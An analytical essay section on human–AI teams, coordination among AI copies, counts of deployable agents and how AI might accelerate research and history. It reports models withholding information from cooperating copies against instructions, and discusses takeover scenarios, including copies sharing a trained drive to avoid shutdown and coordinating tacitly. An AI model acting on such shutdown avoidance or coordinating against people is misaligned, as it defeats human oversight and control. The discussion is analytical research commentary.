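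### Does a person with AI beat AI alone?

Chess has the longest record of such partnerships. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005, an online tournament allowed any combination of humans and machines to enter. Two American amateurs with ordinary computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers, apparently because the amateurs were better at deciding which program to trust. People cited this for years as proof that humans and machines do best together, but the programs eventually improved until the human partner had little to add. The tournaments show that a real human contribution can be temporary, though they were not controlled experiments, and chess, with its fixed rules and clear winners, is unusually easy for a machine to master.

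For a wider range of tasks, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large gain, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

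The average hides a sharp split. Where people were better than the AI, working together beat both of them, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered the result by 0.54. One set of experiments in the sample used the same AI accuracy and the same kind of participants on different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
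| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

If the person and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right about 95% of the time on the birds and 88% on the reviews, so knowing which one to believe could have helped a lot on both tasks. People who knew birds could apparently tell when to overrule the AI, but people judging the reviews couldn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that being worse at a task also makes people worse at judging when to trust the AI.

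In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision. People gained most from AI, by 0.74, in the cases where the AI would have done better without them. An employer who notices that leaving the decision to a person lowers the quality of the work can let the AI decide instead, so the result is a problem for the claim that AI simply strengthens people.

The experiments have limits. The AI systems are now old, and about 85% of the results come from tasks in which people chose from a fixed list of options. On tasks such as writing, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though the gain was not statistically significant. Only three experiments assigned each side in advance the parts of the work it did best. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out any task that neither people nor AI could do alone, and cooperation may matter most on those tasks.

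Newer medical studies suggest that people can stay useful for longer if they are combined with AI in a better way. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind, because doctors and models tend to make different mistakes. Doctors can improve a group's accuracy without being better than the models, as long as their mistakes stay different, but a second opinion adds less as the first becomes more reliable. The analysis also used written cases, which leave out much of what happens in a consultation.

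A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to the full results, which The Lancet published in January 2026, radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it. This is much stronger evidence that AI can help professionals in their ordinary work than a laboratory experiment would provide. But the trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists contributed.

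*Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports on an October 2026 study in which Microsoft's system worked through 304 difficult published cases by asking for information and ordering tests. It reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of them, while individual physicians did so in 22% from memory and 36% with textbooks and online references. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The simulation did not measure whether patients would have recovered, and it did not include teams of specialists or physicians who were using the system. The earlier experiments suggest that, with a lead this large, giving a physician the final say would lower the score. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston, but it will also compare the system's assessments with those that physicians make independently.

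## Would large groups of AIs coordinate better than people do?

Outperforming a hospital takes more than beating a single physician at diagnosis. Most large achievements come from organisations, which spend a lot of effort recruiting and training people, holding meetings, and trying to stop staff from slacking or leaving for a competitor. Premise 2 includes the claim that AIs would avoid much of this effort.

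In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "collective superintelligence" for a system of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. No member would have to be cleverer than a person. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, applied similar reasoning to business in a 2025 essay on fully automated firms. He argued that people pay too much attention to how intelligent one AI will be and too little to what AIs could do as a group because they are software.

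### What copies can do that colleagues can't

The simplest advantage, which today's AI systems already have in full, is that they can be copied. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and any computer with enough memory can run another copy from the same file. A company that wants a second excellent human engineer has to find one, outbid the current employer and wait while the newcomer learns the job. With an AI engineer, it would only have to start another copy. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the new copy can begin with the same weights and background documents as the first.

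Copies could also share what each of them learns. If one copy of a tax model worked out how a new rule applies, its developer could train the lesson into the weights and send the updated weights to every other copy, whereas people would each have to learn the rule themselves. Today's systems mostly lack this advantage, because a model's weights usually stay fixed while it works. What a copy learns is lost at the end of the session unless it writes a note, which the other copies then have to find and read, much as people would.

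Fast communication is a third advantage. According to AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI risk, signals in a computer can travel millions of times faster than signals in a brain. An agent can already read a long report in seconds and send its conclusions to a thousand others at once. But today's agents mostly communicate in ordinary text, and a message contains only part of what its sender knows.

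Finally, copies of one model might have no private interests to reconcile. Employees want pay, promotion and credit, so they sometimes hide bad news or guard what they know. Trammell adds that AIs doing research would presumably not be tempted to leave and found a competitor, and some economic models suggest that this alone would greatly speed up technological progress. Researchers have tested whether today's copies lack private interests, and the results so far are mixed.

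### How many AI workers could there be?

The number of AI workers that could run at the same time is

$$N = \frac{C}{c}$$

where *C* is the total running capacity, in operations per second, and *c* is the capacity that one worker needs.

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky reached his figure of several hundred million copies with a version of this calculation. He assumed that training the first human-level system would take $10^{30}$ operations and that running it would take $10^{14}$ per second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for $10^{16}$ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for a year. These inputs were guesses about 2036. The largest training run in a list of key findings by the research group Epoch AI was Grok 4's, which took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. By Karnofsky's method, that much computing would run only about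 160,000 copies for a year.

However, the owners of a model can run it on far more computers than they used to train it. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports a January 2026 estimate that all the AI chips in the world have the computing power of 15 million H100s. An H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second, so *C* is about $1.5 \times 10^{22}$. With Karnofsky's value for *c*, the world could run 150 million workers. Chips rarely work at their full rated speed, and at a third of it the number would be 50 million.

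The main weakness of this calculation is that the result depends heavily on the choice of *c*. Some estimates use the computing power of a human brain, which people often put at $10^{15}$ operations per second, ten times Karnofsky's figure. In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, dividing OpenAI's capacity by that of a brain gives about 100,000 workers, while Epoch's own method gives about 7 million.

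An estimate of how many AI agents could run at once is better if it starts from what real models use, as *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) does. The supply of a special kind of fast memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so Li and Bye convert expected memory shipments from 2025 to 2027 into a number of chips. They then use measurements of how quickly such chips run current models to estimate how many agents the chips could support. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as between 33 million and 171 million agents running the most capable models at once. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) reports an upper bound of nearly 2 billion with cheap models.

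An agent that ran all week would work 168 hours, compared with 40 for a full-time employee. At that rate, 33 million agents would work as many hours as about 139 million employees, and 171 million agents would work as many as about 718 million. For comparison, *Counting AGIs*, an earlier attempt at the same estimate, puts the full-time US workforce at 135 million in 2024.

An hour of an agent's time isn't the same as an hour of a person's, though, because current agents still can't do many tasks however long they run. The estimate also assumes that companies use the chips for agents, but they need many of them for training and research, and slow construction of data centres could delay the rest. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. If harder work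 takes more tokens, *c* goes up and the number of workers goes down.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Owners can also run fewer agents at higher speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario, predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed. That is as much thinking as 50 million copies would do at human speed. Tens of millions of AI agents therefore seem likely within a few years, but nobody knows how much of a human worker's job each will be able to do.

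### When more agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared the performance of teams of AI agents with that of a single agent. The study tested 260 combinations of task, form of organisation and model, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every combination had the same tools, instructions and total compute, whether it used a team or a single agent.

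Teams with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis. Teams whose members talked directly to each other did 9.2% better on web research. But every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on a planning task from a game.

The tasks differ in how easily they can be divided among agents. One agent can study a company's sales while another studies its debts. In the game, though, each step uses up materials and so changes which steps are possible next. An agent that plans step five before step four has happened may be planning for a situation that never arises. Teams also incur what Kim and colleagues call a "coordination tax", because each agent has to compress what it knows into messages and use part of its budget to read other agents' messages.

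Errors also grew 17.2-fold on their way to the final answer when agents worked separately and nobody checked the results, compared with 4.4-fold under a central coordinator. Teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a task correctly. If that pattern lasts, teams will add less as models improve, which would weaken the claim that AI's main strength will lie in numbers. However, the pattern is loose. The researchers' statistical model accounts for only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it picked the best form of organisation for 87% of the combinations held back to test it.

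In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied larger groups, in which no agent could see the whole problem. They divided data among 2 to 100 copies of one model and asked every copy for the complete answer. For some tasks, the agents' results were easy to combine. To find the largest number in a divided list, each agent only has to report the largest in its part. Sorting the whole list is much harder, because a number in any part might belong anywhere in the sorted list.

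With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the success rate of groups of two was 15% to 49% lower than that of a single agent that had all the data. For groups of 50, it was 80% to 100% lower on the two harder levels. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models in the study, averaged 62% on the easiest level and 12% on the hardest, where groups of 50 or more never succeeded. The agents exchanged information in sensible patterns. On the easiest tasks, DeepSeek's answers earned 88% on a measure that gives partial credit, so the groups often had most of the information they needed but failed to combine it.

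This is a harsh test, because in a real organisation only a few people need the complete answer. The three models were also open ones that anybody can download, which tend to be weaker than the best commercial models. Even so, the success rate fell by half in a group of only two, which counts against the claim that AIs coordinate perfectly.

Two smaller studies found that groups work best at a moderate size. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had groups of 1 to 32 agents build web applications, and each agent used the fewest tokens when there were about eight. Token use doesn't measure the quality of the software. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had up to eight copies of an older model discuss exam questions. In algebra, accuracy rose from 61% with two copies to 73% with four, then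 fell to 65% with eight. They ran only 17 questions three times each, so the fall amounts to four answers out of 51.

All of these experiments compare groups of AIs with a single AI, not with groups of people, who have the same problems. The phrase "mythical man-month" comes from a 1975 book by the software engineer Fred Brooks, who observed that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. So the experiments show that AIs, like people, lose some effectiveness when they have to coordinate, but they don't show whether AIs lose more or less than people do.

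### Reading less and finding more

A group of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten agents, 4,950 for a hundred and about 50 million for ten thousand. If every agent has to follow every other agent's work, the agents in a large group will spend all their time reading.

In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem with ScaleMAS, a system in which agents share work through a common store instead of writing to each other. When an agent finishes a piece of work, it publishes a short note in the store and cites any earlier notes it built on. When other agents search the store, they get at most a fixed number of notes, with frequently cited ones ranked higher. An agent therefore reads no more per search in a large group than in a small one, and it can build on work by agents that have since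 stopped, which is roughly how human culture accumulates.

With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, going from 1 agent to 16 improved the results as follows:

| Task | 1 agent | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions by web research | 38.1% | 65.3% |
| Proving theorems | 24.0% | 56.0% |
| Finding contradictions planted in software manuals | 4.1% | 29.4% |

On the last task, two rival systems in which agents read everything the others had written never got above 7%. With the stronger Claude-5-Sonnet and a harder version of the task, eight ScaleMAS agents found 57.5% of the contradictions, while a single agent found 10.6%. Performance kept improving in groups of up to 128 agents, but on fixing software bugs it levelled off after eight agents.

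Unlike Kim's teams, the larger groups here used more compute in total, so part of the gain came from more attempts. A fairer comparison is between groups that used about the same number of tokens. On web research with Claude-5-Sonnet, eight agents with the shared store scored 79.8%, and four agents that couldn't communicate scored 72.0%. The store therefore added about eight percentage points, a useful gain but much smaller than the table suggests. Still, how agents share information clearly matters a lot, and engineers have only been working on it for a few years, so the heavy losses in *SILO-BENCH* are more likely to reflect current designs than a permanent limit.

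A shared store can't help with steps that have to happen in order. If a fraction *s* of a job is sequential and the rest divides perfectly, *n* workers can speed it up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}$$

When a tenth of a job is sequential, ten workers finish it about 5 times faster than one, and ten thousand workers finish it just under 10 times faster. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because somebody has to try out each change before planning the next. Better tools can shorten the wait, for instance a simulation good enough to let engineers test many changes at once. Trammell therefore expects automation to bring a large, one-off jump in how many researchers can usefully work together, after which progress will depend on how quickly such tools improve.

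### Ten thousand agents on one problem

AI companies have since used much larger groups than any in these experiments. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. They proved that a smooth outside force can drive the speed of a fluid to infinity, and a computer checked the proof. The agents worked about 880,000 hours in total, equal to about 440 years of full-time work for one person.

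In the same month, Anthropic announced that about 950 of its agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. By the same reckoning, the search amounted to ten years of work. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do.

Both problems suited large groups. A proof-checking program rejects any false step, so one agent's mistake can't spread to the others, and a database divides into parts that agents can search separately. The runs show that thousands of agents can work on one problem and produce something valuable. They weren't experiments, though, so they can't show whether a hundred agents with more time would have done as well. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026), the engineer behind the Intel example doubts that such swarms will greatly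 increase what AI can do.

It is also unclear how much credit the agents deserve. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports a similar complaint from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who says a team in Copenhagen had already made essentially the same discovery and shared it with Claude. Mestre doesn't allege deliberate copying but suspects that people guided the search more than Anthropic implied. If people supplied the main idea in either case, the agents' achievement there was to carry it out very quickly.

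### Do copies help one another?

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether copies of one model cooperate when they lose nothing by it. The study divided 100 pieces of information among ten copies. Each copy had tasks that required four pieces, some of which it usually had to request from other copies. There was no penalty for asking or answering, senders kept whatever they sent, and a public list showed who had what. The instructions told every copy to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

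A simple program that always asked and always answered completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. The researchers ran eight models under the same rules. They then ran them again with a program making all the requests, and once more with a program answering them. For five of the models, the results as a percentage of 204 were:

| Model | Ordinary run | Program asks | Program answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
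| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the tasks, since it reached 95% when a program answered requests for it, but it reached only 15% when it had to answer them itself. Yadav and colleagues conclude that several models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it, and in their written reasoning the agents explicitly decided to do so. The results for o3-mini fit this conclusion less well. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary run, yet its score fell from 50% to 17% when a program did the asking. The flood of automatic requests may have confused the agents, in which case unwillingness would not explain all the low scores in those runs.

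The best two models cooperated well, so AIs don't inevitably withhold information from each other. But copies with the same weights won't necessarily act as a team. Each copy had its own tasks and earnings, and some seem to have treated the others as competitors. A small bonus for sharing largely stopped the withholding, as it might with human employees. The models date from 2025, and eight are too few to establish whether more capable models cooperate less.

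### From one task to one bloc

A takeover like the one Karnofsky describes requires much more than teamwork on a task. On Cold Takes, he asks readers to suppose that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he leaves why they would do so for later essays. In a footnote, he says only that they would have many ways to coordinate, such as opening email accounts and writing to each other. AIs could communicate this way, but that wouldn't automatically give them the same goals.

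AIs also work for owners who compete. Epoch AI reports that five companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of it that year, but in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects that the top developers could take a much larger share within a few years. Thousands of businesses rent the same few models, so there is less variety among AIs than these figures suggest. Two law firms on opposite sides of a case might both use copies of one model, and the copies will work against each other as long as they follow instructions.

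Copies would be more likely to act together if they had a goal that came from their training rather than their instructions. Suppose training accidentally left a model with a strong tendency to avoid being shut down. Every copy would have that tendency, whichever company it worked for. The copies might not even need to communicate, since each could predict the others' actions by considering what it would do in their place. This is a serious possibility, and the experiment with ten copies can't rule it out, because it tested whether copies follow an instruction to cooperate, not whether they share a hidden aim. But a shared aim of this kind would unite only copies of the same model. Models from different developers would probably have different accidental goals, and they would have to bargain with each other, as rival states do.

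Copies can also make the same mistakes. If three advisers are each wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong only about 10% of the time. But if all three make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong 20% of the time, even with a thousand more copies. Trammell illustrates this by suggesting that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

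Shared mistakes could look like a conspiracy from outside. If most banks used one model to judge risk, they might all refuse the same borrowers or sell the same shares at the same time, without any plan. Such failures could do a lot of harm, but they don't help AIs keep power. Shared flaws would even be a weakness in a conflict with people, because anyone who found a way to disable one copy could use it on all the others.

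Trammell expects developers to make AI teams more varied over time, perhaps more varied than human teams, because neural networks are easier to alter than brains. That variety would make the teams better at catching their own errors, but it would also make it less safe to assume that all their members have the same goals.

The slower scenario, in which competition displaces people, doesn't require AIs to form a bloc. A freight company, for example, only needs its own agents to work together better than its competitor's staff do. It can run copies of a single model, give them all the same records and keep every message they exchange. Rivalry between owners makes a united front of AIs less likely, but it also gives each owner a reason to coordinate its own agents this way before the others do.

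## How much faster would history run?

A freight company whose agents coordinate well can reprice its routes before a rival has called a meeting. If laboratories, ministries and armies gained the same advantage, history would run faster, in the sense that each year would contain more discoveries, institutional changes and strategic moves, such as mergers and arms build-ups. These need not speed up at the same rate, and much of the worry about speed is that discoveries would get far ahead of the institutions that have to deal with them.

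AI could speed up discovery by thinking faster than people, adding more thinkers or improving AI itself. Extra thinkers help only when the work can be divided, but faster thinking helps even when each step depends on the one before. A chain of reasoning that takes a mathematician a month might take a fast enough machine an afternoon. AI that improves AI would increase both the speed and the number of thinkers, and the improved systems could then work on the next improvement, so progress might keep accelerating by itself.

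### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to do researchers' work would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that human research effort, the number of researchers times their average productivity, grows by about 4% a year. When they wrote, AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year.

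MacAskill and Moorhouse get the second figure by multiplying trends. Each year, developers were using 4.5 times as much compute for their largest training runs, and better methods were making that compute three times as effective. Together these amount to more than a tenfold gain a year, and they think this also makes a model of any given ability about ten times cheaper to run. The cost of matching GPT-3.5 fell about 500-fold in under three years, which supports this estimate. The compute available for running models was also growing 2.5-fold a year, and multiplying that by ten gives 25.

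A quantity that grows this fast soon dwarfs one that grows at 4%. If AI did a hundredth as much research as people this year, it would do a quarter as much next year and about six times as much the year after.

Fitting a century of progress into ten years would still take an enormous amount of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard growth model in which returns diminish because easy discoveries run out and researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. In this model, research effort has to grow at least 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling every year. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If effort grows by 4% a year, the next hundred years will contain about 1,240 times as much research as this year. Doing all of it in ten years would require effort to average 124 times its present level. If effort grew at a steady rate to produce that average, it would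 end the decade roughly a thousand times higher than it is now.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious scenario assumes that AI matches human researchers only after training runs have stopped growing, and that AI does not set off a self-sustaining cycle of improvement in its own software. Research effort then grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold in a decade, which is enough in the model for more than 300 years of progress. To allow for experiments and equipment, they raise the requirement from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, and the cautious scenario still exceeds it by a factor of 1,000.

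I would trust that allowance less than any other part of the case if it stood alone, because it is a guess about how far thinking can replace experiments.

No amount of extra thinking can make up for a missing experiment unless chemists can find the answer in old data, in which case a tenfold allowance may be generous. The scenario also starts when AI matches human researchers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect within twenty years and perhaps within ten.

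Progress could be faster still if AI kept improving its own software without needing more chips. For this to continue, each doubling of research effort has to at least double the software's performance. If the first AI systems doing this research made their successors twice as good, but those successors managed only a factor of 1.5 and the next generation less, progress would fade after a brief burst. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of self-sustaining progress at about even, because doubling the effort put into software has generally more than doubled its performance in the past.

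The past record could be misleading because some methods greatly improve efficiency only in very large training runs, a possibility Davidson (2026) examines in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In Davidson's hypothetical example, a method improves efficiency by 10% in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. Some of the apparent progress in ideas would then depend on growing computing power and would stop if that growth stopped. Davidson expects the effect to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, but wants them to publish the data that would settle the question.

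### Less time to react

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a decade by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into it. In their version, people walk on the moon in 1929, and the Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis takes 31 hours instead of thirteen days, which gives President Kennedy 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a very different and far riskier course.

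Brains, elections and court hearings would keep roughly their present pace while technology sped up. If everything sped up equally, including people, only the dates would change. To illustrate this mismatch, MacAskill and Moorhouse offer another comparison, in which the century takes its usual hundred years but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the usual rate of change, a four-year presidential term would contain forty years of new technology.

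AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* claims that AI could make technology and society change too quickly for people to have any real part in choosing what happens. People need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response, and a future they have no part in choosing will probably be bad for them. AI Impacts compares this to stopping a car. At 100 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes one second to react travels 28 metres before touching the brakes, so even perfect brakes can't prevent a collision with an obstacle 20 metres away.

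AI Impacts also lists doubts about this argument. Deliberate steering may have had little to do with civilisation's survival so far, and the same reasoning would have justified alarm about many earlier technologies. The most important reply is that AI would also help people detect and respond to dangers faster. It could spot a new disease in hospital records, estimate its spread and draft a plan before officials had finished reading the first reports.

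Many cars already brake by themselves, which prevents crashes without any decision by the driver. Leaving the driver out hardly matters when everyone agrees on the goal, such as not hitting a wall, but leaving people out of a choice between war and a humiliating settlement would matter. An AI adviser could condense a week of analysis into a page, but the president would still need time to think and to win over allies. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such advisers to help a good deal, though they think human brains and institutional schedules will still be a limit. So the reply works better against the claim that speed will bring disaster than against the claim that it will make people lose control, because the quickest way to keep up would often be to let AI decide.

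### The steps that can't be hurried

How far events can accelerate depends heavily on their slowest steps. The formula that limits large groups of workers applies here too, with speed in place of numbers. If a fraction *s* of a process cannot be hurried and the rest runs *k* times faster, the whole speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/k}$$

Suppose a project takes 100 days, ten of them spent waiting for a permit. If AI does the other 90 days of work 100 times faster, that work takes 0.9 days and the whole project takes 10.9, which is about 9 times faster. No AI could make the project more than 10 times faster, because the permit would still take ten days.

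| Share that can't be hurried | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The researcher Thomas Kwa applies this reasoning to programmers at Anthropic. If the rest of their job is a strict bottleneck, it limits how much more code they can produce, however fast AI writes it. If writing code used to take half their time, they can at most double their output.

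Economists have built the same idea into models of growth. In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled an economy that needs many different tasks, where plenty of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another. A version with only two kinds of task is

$$Y = \left(s\,x_1^{\rho} + (1-s)\,x_2^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where *Y* is output, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts of slow and fast work, and a negative ρ means that the two are poor substitutes. If ρ is −1, slow work stays at 1 and fast work rises to *k*, this becomes the bottleneck formula. Suppose software makes up 2% of such an economy. Unlimited software would then raise output by only about 2%.

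Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply a task-based model to key sectors of the American economy. They find that within individual tasks, machine productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than human productivity. Automation helps mainly by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by the two economists, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

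But their forecasts are modest. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites figures from the paper in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100. In the economists' fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). That critical reply forecasts at least 30%, on the view that automation will come sooner. Even 13% growth would be extraordinary, since it would double the economy in under six years, compared with under three at 30%.

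Optimists also reply that AI would remove the slow steps one after another. Simulations could replace some experiments, and robots could run others. If experiments remained scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of thought to designing the best ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that average progress could be fast even if one field were slow, since mathematics and computing could advance by a century while particle physics stood still. In the table, when the rest of the work runs a hundred times faster, reducing the slow part from 10% to 1% raises the overall speed-up from about 9 times to about 50 times.

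*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) accepts that weak links can disappear but argues that the vast majority must do so before growth accelerates, which delays the large gains. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which one. Growth might not have to wait for every human job to be automated, though, because the economy can expand without more of some kinds of work, which the economist Pascual Restrepo calls supplementary.

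The weak-link models are persuasive about living standards, which depend on housing, care and much else besides software. They are a poorer guide to strategic events, because a new weapon can upset the balance between two states even if most of the economy has not been automated. Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks. Someone using an AI that is superhuman only at software could break into the financial system or a virology laboratory, and damage to one essential part can disable a whole system. AI could therefore become dangerous while economic growth still looked ordinary.

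### Measurements from inside AI research

AI research is a good place to look for early acceleration, because its workers adopt new models first and much of their work is software. The most detailed study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks. They examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees.

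METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On an index of AI capabilities, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively judged that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

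*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the result. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because it might help competitors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders can check the benchmark trend, but they have to rely on METR's judgment about whether it is likely to continue.

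Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling the pace of research labour, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better methods, so for better methods alone to double progress, they have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, so Cotra estimates that labour has to speed up roughly tenfold.

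Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which is consistent with this, although self-reports are weak evidence. Under the bottleneck formula, if a tenfold gain only doubles the overall pace, 44% of the process cannot be sped up. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation brings superintelligence within a year. But in the same simple model, doubling the pace of new methods again without more compute for experiments would take at least another fourfold increase in labour.

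How much of the acceleration comes from AI is also in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

$$L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is the compute used for research. Ten times the labour raises progress only about 3.5-fold, whereas ten times as much of both raises it tenfold. A company whose researchers become faster therefore has good reason to give them more compute. Tadepalli finds that allowing for this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Some of the disagreement is about how to assign credit, since faster researchers are what make the extra compute worth buying. But it affects the forecast, because a company can copy AI researchers at will and cannot copy chips.

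New training methods can also speed up progress without AI doing any research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 on three of four measures. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, seem to have driven the acceleration, and they have improved about two to three times as fast as other models. They probably explain less of METR's result, because they were already available for most of METR's baseline period.

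In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If that 26% took no time and the rest went no faster, the work overall would go only about 1.35 times as fast. So if METR's doubling is mostly due to AI, AI must also be speeding up the work that people lead. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, weakly supported by half a year of data, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may have nearly automated it by the end of that year.

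Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. This makes it more plausible that AI could improve AI without waiting for new chip factories, although Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

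Kaplan also published the trend in Anthropic's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that companies use this measure to set limits on their own progress. Pretraining loss leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore make large gains in research ability without these appearing in the loss curve.

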